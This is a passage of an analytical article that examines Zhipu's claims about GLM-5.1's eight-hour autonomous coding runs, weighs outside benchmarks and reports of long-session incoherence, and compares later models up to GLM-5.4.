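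Zhipu also says the run lasted exactly eight hours, which suggests that a time limit ended it. It is unclear whether GLM-5.1 ever reviewed its work and found nothing left to do.

The announcement includes a video of the commits (saved changes to the code) and describes each one as a substantial development rather than a patch of four or five lines. Large commits show that the code was changing, but not that the terminal accepts commands or that the editor saves files. Zhipu doesn't seem to have published a live version where people could try both.

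The announcement also mentions 4.8 megabytes of accompanying files. That would be a great deal of code. At about four characters per token, it comes to

4,800,000 / 4 = 1.2 million tokens,

so GLM-5.1 would have had to write about 42 tokens of finished code per second for eight hours, with no time to reason, test or rewrite anything. Most likely, much of the 4.8 megabytes consists of fonts, images or ready-made software libraries. A font with thousands of Chinese characters can take up several megabytes alone.

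Zhipu equates the result with a week's work by four developers. At 40 hours each, that is 160 hours, or 20 times the length of the run. The company doesn't explain the estimate, which is also a poor comparison for 2026, when a developer could have an AI agent write most of the code, as Leiter did.

The 655 iterations that some accounts attribute to this run belong only to the vector database run. Build Fast with AI, for example, writes in one sentence that GLM-5.1 built the desktop, ran 655 iterations and sped up a vector database, as if all three were part of a single demonstration.

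### Do other models stop early?

Zhipu claims that most models, in a single run, stop after a taskbar and a placeholder window or two. According to Lushbinary, the claim covers earlier versions of GLM. Neither Lushbinary nor Novita AI names any other model that Zhipu tried here, although Novita AI names all four in the GPU comparison.

The set-ups also differed. The other models had a single run and weren't prompted to continue, while a harness sent GLM-5.1 back to work each time it finished. Lushbinary describes GLM-5.1's early version, a taskbar and a simple window, as similar to what a short session would produce. If so, GLM-5.1 also began with a basic desktop and might have stopped there without the harness.

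Lushbinary nevertheless claims that only GLM-5.1 keeps making useful progress for the full eight hours. There is no evidence for this, because no account mentions another model being run in the same loop. As in the database run, the comparison changes both the model and the working conditions at once.

There is a good reply on Zhipu's behalf. A loop can make a model continue, but it can't make the additional work useful. A weak model may answer every review by changing the wallpaper, or it may break an old feature each time it adds a new one. A simple calculation shows how much this second failing matters. Suppose a model adds one working feature per round, and each round also breaks a fixed share b of the existing features. After t rounds, the number of working features is

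F = (1 − (1 − b)^t) / b.

| Share broken per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.1 | 31.8 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |

The two models look fairly similar after ten rounds. After fifty, the careful one has three times as many working features as the careless one, which has stopped making progress despite doing as much work as before. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same loop could help one model far more than another.

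Such a difference is plausible here because GLM-5 levelled off well before GLM-5.1 in the GPU run, with the same number of turns. But the desktop task had no score, so GLM-5.1 had to notice by itself when something had become worse, and doing well on the GPU task doesn't guarantee that.

The harness may also have helped by managing the session's history. In zixuanlimit's launch-day Hacker News thread, several users wrote that GLM-5.1 began to produce gibberish once a session grew past roughly 100,000 tokens, and worked well again if they condensed the history. One of them suspected Zhipu's servers rather than the model. Either way, repeating the desktop run with a harness that manages the history badly could produce a much worse result from the same weights.

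A proper test would give GLM-5.1, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same prompt, with and without the loop, and repeat each combination several times. If all three built a full set of programs with the loop and only a skeleton without it, the harness would explain most of the result. If GLM-5 instead spent its eight hours on small details such as the taskbar, GLM-5.1's better result would be due to whatever Zhipu changed in training.

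### Objections at launch

In the same discussion, the user gavinray called the "8 hour Linux Desktop" disingenuous, because only the fine print revealed that it was a browser page. The criticism is justified for Zhipu's announcement, which calls the result a "fully functional Linux desktop system". Most readers would take that to mean software that runs a computer. The prompt is accurate, since it asks for a "Linux-style" desktop and a web application.

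*And Folks, We Have a Vibe-Coded Linux Desktop!* (Rudra, 2026) describes Starling, a real Linux desktop with its own compositor and window manager. One developer built it by directing Anthropic's Claude for about six months, and it still has many rough edges and incomplete features. Starling and GLM-5.1's browser desktop differ too much to compare their development speed, but Starling gives an idea of how much harder a real desktop is to build. Another user in the discussion would have preferred to see GLM-5.1 attempt a real desktop, even if it failed.

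gavinray also doubted Zhipu's claim of "50 applications from scratch", and guessed that the web browser and many of the others were iframes. An iframe is an element that displays one web page inside another. For the browser, the guess is very likely right. A web page has few other ways to show a website, and writing a new browser engine would be a far larger project than the whole desktop. Many websites also refuse to load in an iframe, so such a browser would leave them blank.

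For the other programs, an iframe alone is weak evidence that GLM-5.1 used someone else's work. Developers sometimes put a program such as a calculator in its own page to keep its code separate, and GLM-5.1 could have written that page too. gavinray hadn't seen the code and presented the claim as a guess.

The figure of 50 also calls for caution because most of the programs must be small. Eight hours divided by 50 is less than ten minutes, or about 24 steps, per program, even if the window manager and all the reviews took no time. The Decoder and Novita AI name only the file browser, terminal, text editor, system monitor and calculator, plus some games.

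Others objected that too little had been published. One user called the desktop "a big claim without the source and prompting", and another asked for the harness. The source code would be the most useful, because readers could use it to settle the question about iframes within minutes and check whether the system monitor measures anything.

### What a score would need

Zhipu says that how good a desktop is depends on complete functions, a consistent appearance and the quality of interaction. No single number can measure all of these, and any other kind of assessment would also miss something. The criteria can conflict, since a desktop with ten reliable programs may be better or worse than one with fifty that barely work, depending on what the user wants.

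The simplest test is a feature checklist. Before the run, someone lists actions that should work, such as creating a file in the file browser, changing it in the text editor and reading the new version in the terminal. A script then performs them in a real browser, and the score is the share that succeed. The model must not see the list, or it may build only what the list covers. If Zhipu kept the commit history, it could still test the existing run by restoring the desktop as it stood after each hour and running the same checks on all eight versions. This would show whether the eighth hour was useful.

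Blind comparison works better than a checklist for judging appearance. People try two desktops without knowing which model built each, and choose the one they prefer. If 60 of 100 people choose the same one, the result is suggestive but not conclusive, because two equally good desktops would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Each model would also need to build several desktops, since a single good one may be luck. Code Arena, a public ranking of models, uses blind votes on front-end work (the visible part of websites and apps). 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its later GLM-5.2 came first there among available models. But people who try a desktop for a few minutes may not notice that its system monitor shows invented numbers.

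Code review would find that problem, along with duplicated code, security holes and parts that nobody could safely change. Outsiders have done such a review of a much larger program written by AI agents. In early 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spend a week building a web browser. The agents wrote more than three million lines of Rust. The Decoder calls the code nearly unmaintainable and reports that the Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses software quality, placed it in the bottom 5% of all the systems the firm had evaluated.

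Three million lines in a week is about five lines per second, so no team could have read the code as it appeared. Neither the amount of code nor the length of the run showed how good the project was, though both made it look impressive.

The code for GLM-5.1's desktop may well be in better shape. It is far smaller, and one model working in sequence avoids the conflicts that arise when hundreds of agents change the same program. Code quality also matters less in a demonstration that nobody has to maintain for years. But an agent on a long task has to keep working on its own code, and new programs are harder to add when the existing ones are poorly organized. Reviewing the desktop's code would also help predict whether GLM-5.1 could have kept improving it beyond eight hours.

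## What outside tests and later models show

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat any of the three runs with GLM-5.1's public weights. The price of the model's output is probably not the obstacle. At 3 to 12 cents per call, the range used in the earlier estimate for the database run, even the GPU task's 60,000 turns would cost roughly $1,700 to $7,000, plus rent for the H100s. Running the model on one's own hardware is much harder. A commenter in the launch-day Hacker News discussion pointed out that even a version compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up 361 GB. If a repeat with that version fell short of Zhipu's results, the compression might be the reason.

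Zhipu also replaced GLM-5.1 after ten weeks, so anyone who could afford a long run soon had a better open model to use. Outsiders have tested GLM-5.1 on other tasks, most of them much shorter.

### Tests by outsiders

Gert Labs ranks models on hundreds of game-like environments. In some, the model writes a program that plays the game, either in one attempt or through a harness that lets it use tools and revise its code. In others, it makes every move itself, as Gert Labs explained in another Hacker News discussion. The day after GLM-5.1's release, Gert Labs wrote that the model was competitive with the best models in both settings, but more impressive in a single attempt than as an agent. Zhipu had instead advertised the model's strength as an agent.

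Gert Labs suspected that the causes were "context rot", a decline in a model's work as its input grows, and too much training on standard tools. It gives models unfamiliar, changing tools alongside the usual command line, while Zhipu had optimised GLM-5.1 for widely used programs such as Claude Code. The model may therefore do better in Zhipu's set-up than with a company's own tools. But Gert Labs was still collecting samples and gave no scores in its post. Another participant, XCSme, found GLM-5.1 worse than GLM-5 on a private set of tests and concluded nearly the opposite, that Zhipu had improved the model's agent work but weakened its general ability.

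Blind votes give a firmer result, though for smaller jobs. On Arena's Code leaderboard, GLM-5.1 reached 1,530 points within days, against 1,548 for the better of two Claude Opus 4.6 entries, according to *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*. On this scale, a lead of 18 points means that the stronger model wins about

1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 53%

of direct comparisons. GLM-5.1 was nearly level with Claude in the eyes of people judging its output, but they weren't judging eight hours of work.

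Povilas Korop, who runs the YouTube channel AI Coder Daily, asked GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a checklist application from a single prompt with Laravel, a PHP framework for websites. GLM-5.1 took about 20 minutes, including tests, and cost $2.15. It seemed unfamiliar with two of the interface libraries, which slowed it down. Claude took less than six minutes and produced a more polished application. When Korop had Claude review GLM-5.1's code, it found no major errors, only places to optimise. The test covered one task with one run per model, and server speed affects the times, so it shows little more than that GLM-5.1 can finish a small application without help.

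Vending-Bench 2 is closer to Zhipu's subject. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in the account at the end. It has to remember orders, prices and stock over a long series of decisions, and an early mistake leaves less money for later purchases. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.1 FP8*, a copy of the model card from a company that hosts AI models, lists these balances:

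| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 |

GLM-5.1 earned 27% more than GLM-5 but ended with 30% less than Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order in the GPU run, which makes both results a little more believable. Andon Labs created the benchmark, but it isn't clear whether Andon Labs or Zhipu ran GLM-5.1 on it, or how many simulated years went into each figure.

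### Loss of coherence in long sessions

The most worrying reports for work that lasts hours are of gibberish in long sessions. In the launch-day discussion, the user bigyabai, who ran GLM-5.1 in OpenCode, a program for coding agents, said the model was likely to produce gibberish beyond 128,000 tokens. Another user, alex7o, preferred GLM-5.1's TypeScript code to that of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, but saw the model become incoherent in some long sessions. Several of alex7o's other sessions went past 200,000 tokens without trouble.

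Both accounts can be true if the failure is common but not certain. GLM-5.1's window holds just over 200,000 tokens, so alex7o's good sessions either nearly filled it or continued after the harness had condensed older material. Neither user counted failures, and people are more likely to post about a model that breaks down than about one that works. One reader asked whether the commenters had used the model for more than a few hours. These posts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs.

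The cause could lie in the training. Zhipu lengthened GLM-5's context window in stages, so the model was probably trained least on the longest inputs. The trouble reportedly starts near 128,000 tokens, the limit of the middle stage, which fits this explanation but may be a coincidence. Another possible cause is GLM-5.1's sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer picks the earlier tokens that each new token can draw on. If the indexer misses the line that defines a variable, the model has to continue without it. This would explain forgotten details better than it would explain gibberish.

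The fault could instead lie with the servers. A subscriber to Zhipu's "Coding Lite" plan complained that the model went in circles, reversed its own decisions and inserted Chinese characters, and blamed heavy compression. Because the weights are open, someone could in principle easily check this by replaying a failed session on independent servers with the original weights. If the gibberish came back, the model itself would be at fault.

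None of this contradicts Zhipu's demonstrations, because their harnesses could have summarized the history well before it reached 128,000 tokens. But each summary can omit something the model needs later, such as why it abandoned an idea 200 iterations ago.

### Running time and task length

Korop's test also illustrates why running time is a poor measure of ability. GLM-5.1 worked more than three times as long as Claude on the same application, and its version was less polished. Slow servers, slow tests and long deliberation all add to running time.

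METR's time horizon instead uses the time that people need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long a human expert would take for each of its tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the expert's time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The agent's own running time doesn't enter the formula.

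METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. If β were 1, that model would succeed at about 89% of tasks that take an expert 20 minutes and 25% of those that take eight hours. METR based the estimate on a whole set of tasks, but it is still rough, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR doesn't appear to have published a time horizon for GLM-5.1, so there seems to be no measured figure to compare with Zhipu's eight hours. METR says it skips some releases because its capacity is limited. To have an eight-hour horizon, GLM-5.1 would need to complete about half of a varied set of tasks that each take an expert eight hours. The desktop run doesn't establish that, even if it replaced 160 hours of human work as Zhipu estimates, because it was a single project with no pass mark.

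### GLM-5.2 and what GLM-5.1 lacked

Some of the most useful evidence about GLM-5.1 comes from the tests Zhipu used to promote its successor. *GLM-5.2* (2026), the 17 June launch post, emphasises three benchmarks of long tasks. FrontierSWE consists of open-ended technical projects that take hours to tens of hours, including systems optimisation and machine-learning research. PostTrainBench gives an agent an H100 and measures how much the agent can improve small language models by further training. SWE-Marathon includes building compilers, optimising GPU kernels and developing complete online services.

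*GLM-5.2-FP8*, Zhipu's model card, names an outside evaluator for each of the three. For contrast, the last row of the table covers a test in which models fix individual problems from real software projects.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 30.5 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 75.1 |
| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 20.1 | 34.3 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
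| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 1.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Zhipu | 58.4 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the fairest comparison because it was already out when Zhipu released GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 beats it on the individual fixes. Zhipu promoted GLM-5.1 for its endurance, but the model trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three long tests, if only slightly on PostTrainBench.

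The SWE-Marathon score of 1.0 is especially low, and the benchmark includes kernel optimisation, the subject of Zhipu's second demonstration. But a model can make steady progress on a hard project without ever finishing it. Zhipu's database and GPU tasks gave credit for even small gains in speed, so they suited GLM-5.1 better than a test that requires a complete, working compiler.

FrontierSWE reports "dominance" scores. GLM-5.2's score fell from 74.4 in June to 67.5 in August, which suggests that a model's score depends on the others in the ranking. GLM-5.1's 30.5 therefore shouldn't be read as 30.5% of projects completed.

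Zhipu's own test of building applications gave a similar result. GLM-5.1 scored 21 out of 70, GLM-5.2 scored 48, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 56. If each point is one application, the 27-point gap between the two Zhipu models is far too large to be chance, but Claude's lead over GLM-5.2 might not hold up in a second test. The desktop run was probably better than GLM-5.1's typical work, since the model scored only 30% here and companies naturally show off projects that went well.

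The most obvious difference between the two models is the context window, which holds a million tokens in GLM-5.2, about five times as many as in GLM-5.1. If each of the 6,000 calls in the database run added 3,000 tokens of results and reasoning, the total would be 18 million tokens, enough to fill GLM-5.1's window about 89 times and GLM-5.2's 18 times. With GLM-5.2, a harness would still have to condense the history, but far less often, and the model could look back over about 330 calls instead of fewer than 70.

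To reduce the computation needed for such long inputs, Zhipu had every four layers share one indexer, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at full length. It also trained the model on much more long agent work, including performance optimisation and complex debugging. In the launch post, Zhipu argues that a million-token window is easy to claim and much harder to keep reliable through a long, messy coding session, which seems consistent with the gibberish users saw at 128,000 tokens.

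GLM-5.2 differs from GLM-5.1 in its context window, architecture and training, so its scores can't show which of these changes would have helped GLM-5.1 most. The outside evaluators also gave the models up to a million tokens of context, more than GLM-5.1 could use.

### GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4

GLM-5.3, from August 2026, helps separate these causes. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains come from the later stages of training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists a rise from 67.5 to 78.1 on FrontierSWE, which Proximal again ran, and from 19.4 to 42.5 on a revised SWE-Marathon. GLM-5.2 already had a long context window, so that was evidently not enough by itself.

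SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on exercises in practice environments modelled on real software projects. AI agents built the environments and wrote the exercises, some of which took days to complete. A separate "judge agent" checked that the exercises were solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted them. GLM-5.1 may have had little or no practice with tasks of that length, but Zhipu has never described GLM-5.1's training in enough detail to confirm this.

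One caveat to the SWE-Marathon gain is that Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 itself this time. For one task, it also replaced the benchmark's cheating checks, which it said could reject valid solutions, with inspection by a language model. An outside result also shows GLM-5.3 improving on GLM-5.2. Verdent reports that the public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a coding test with 113 tasks, has GLM-5.3 at 69% and GLM-5.2 at 44%. Zhipu's own figures, 66.9% and 46.2%, are close to these and show a somewhat smaller gain.

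GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, takes a different approach. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, explains that Zhipu converted the GLM-5 base model into a "loop transformer", which sends each token through some of its layers more than once. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice with the same weights, and the last 24 run once. Each token thus passes through

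26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106

layers instead of 78, or 36% more, without any more layers to store.

In a controlled comparison on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, looping raised the score on a test of reasoning over long documents from 40.3 to 47.7. The looped model also wrote between 2% and 15% fewer tokens, which would fill an agent's context window more slowly. But the looped version used about 10% more computation in training, and Zhipu has published no benchmark table for GLM-5.4 itself. In the only result for the full model, it won 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%, on tasks that Zhipu hasn't specified.

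Zhipu admits that GLM-5.4 tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction, but says this improves accuracy. In early outside tests that Maier cites, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competing model to finish a set of coding tasks at its highest effort setting. A model with this tendency could spend eight hours on work that another finishes in two.

GLM-5.4 can also process images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). This could matter more than the loop for a task like the desktop, since GLM-5.1 had to review a visual product without seeing it. Outsiders can't yet run GLM-5.4 on their own machines because Zhipu plans to release the weights only after further safety work, as Willison notes in *GLM-5.4* (2026).

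Zhipu doesn't appear to have rerun any of the three demonstrations with a later model. The model cards for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 list standard benchmarks, and the GLM-5.4 announcement has new demonstrations, including a music video made with code and a robot arm modelled in design software. Running GLM-5.3 on the database task with the same harness and machine would be an easy way to learn whether 21,500 QPS was near the hardware's limit or only the most GLM-5.1 could achieve.
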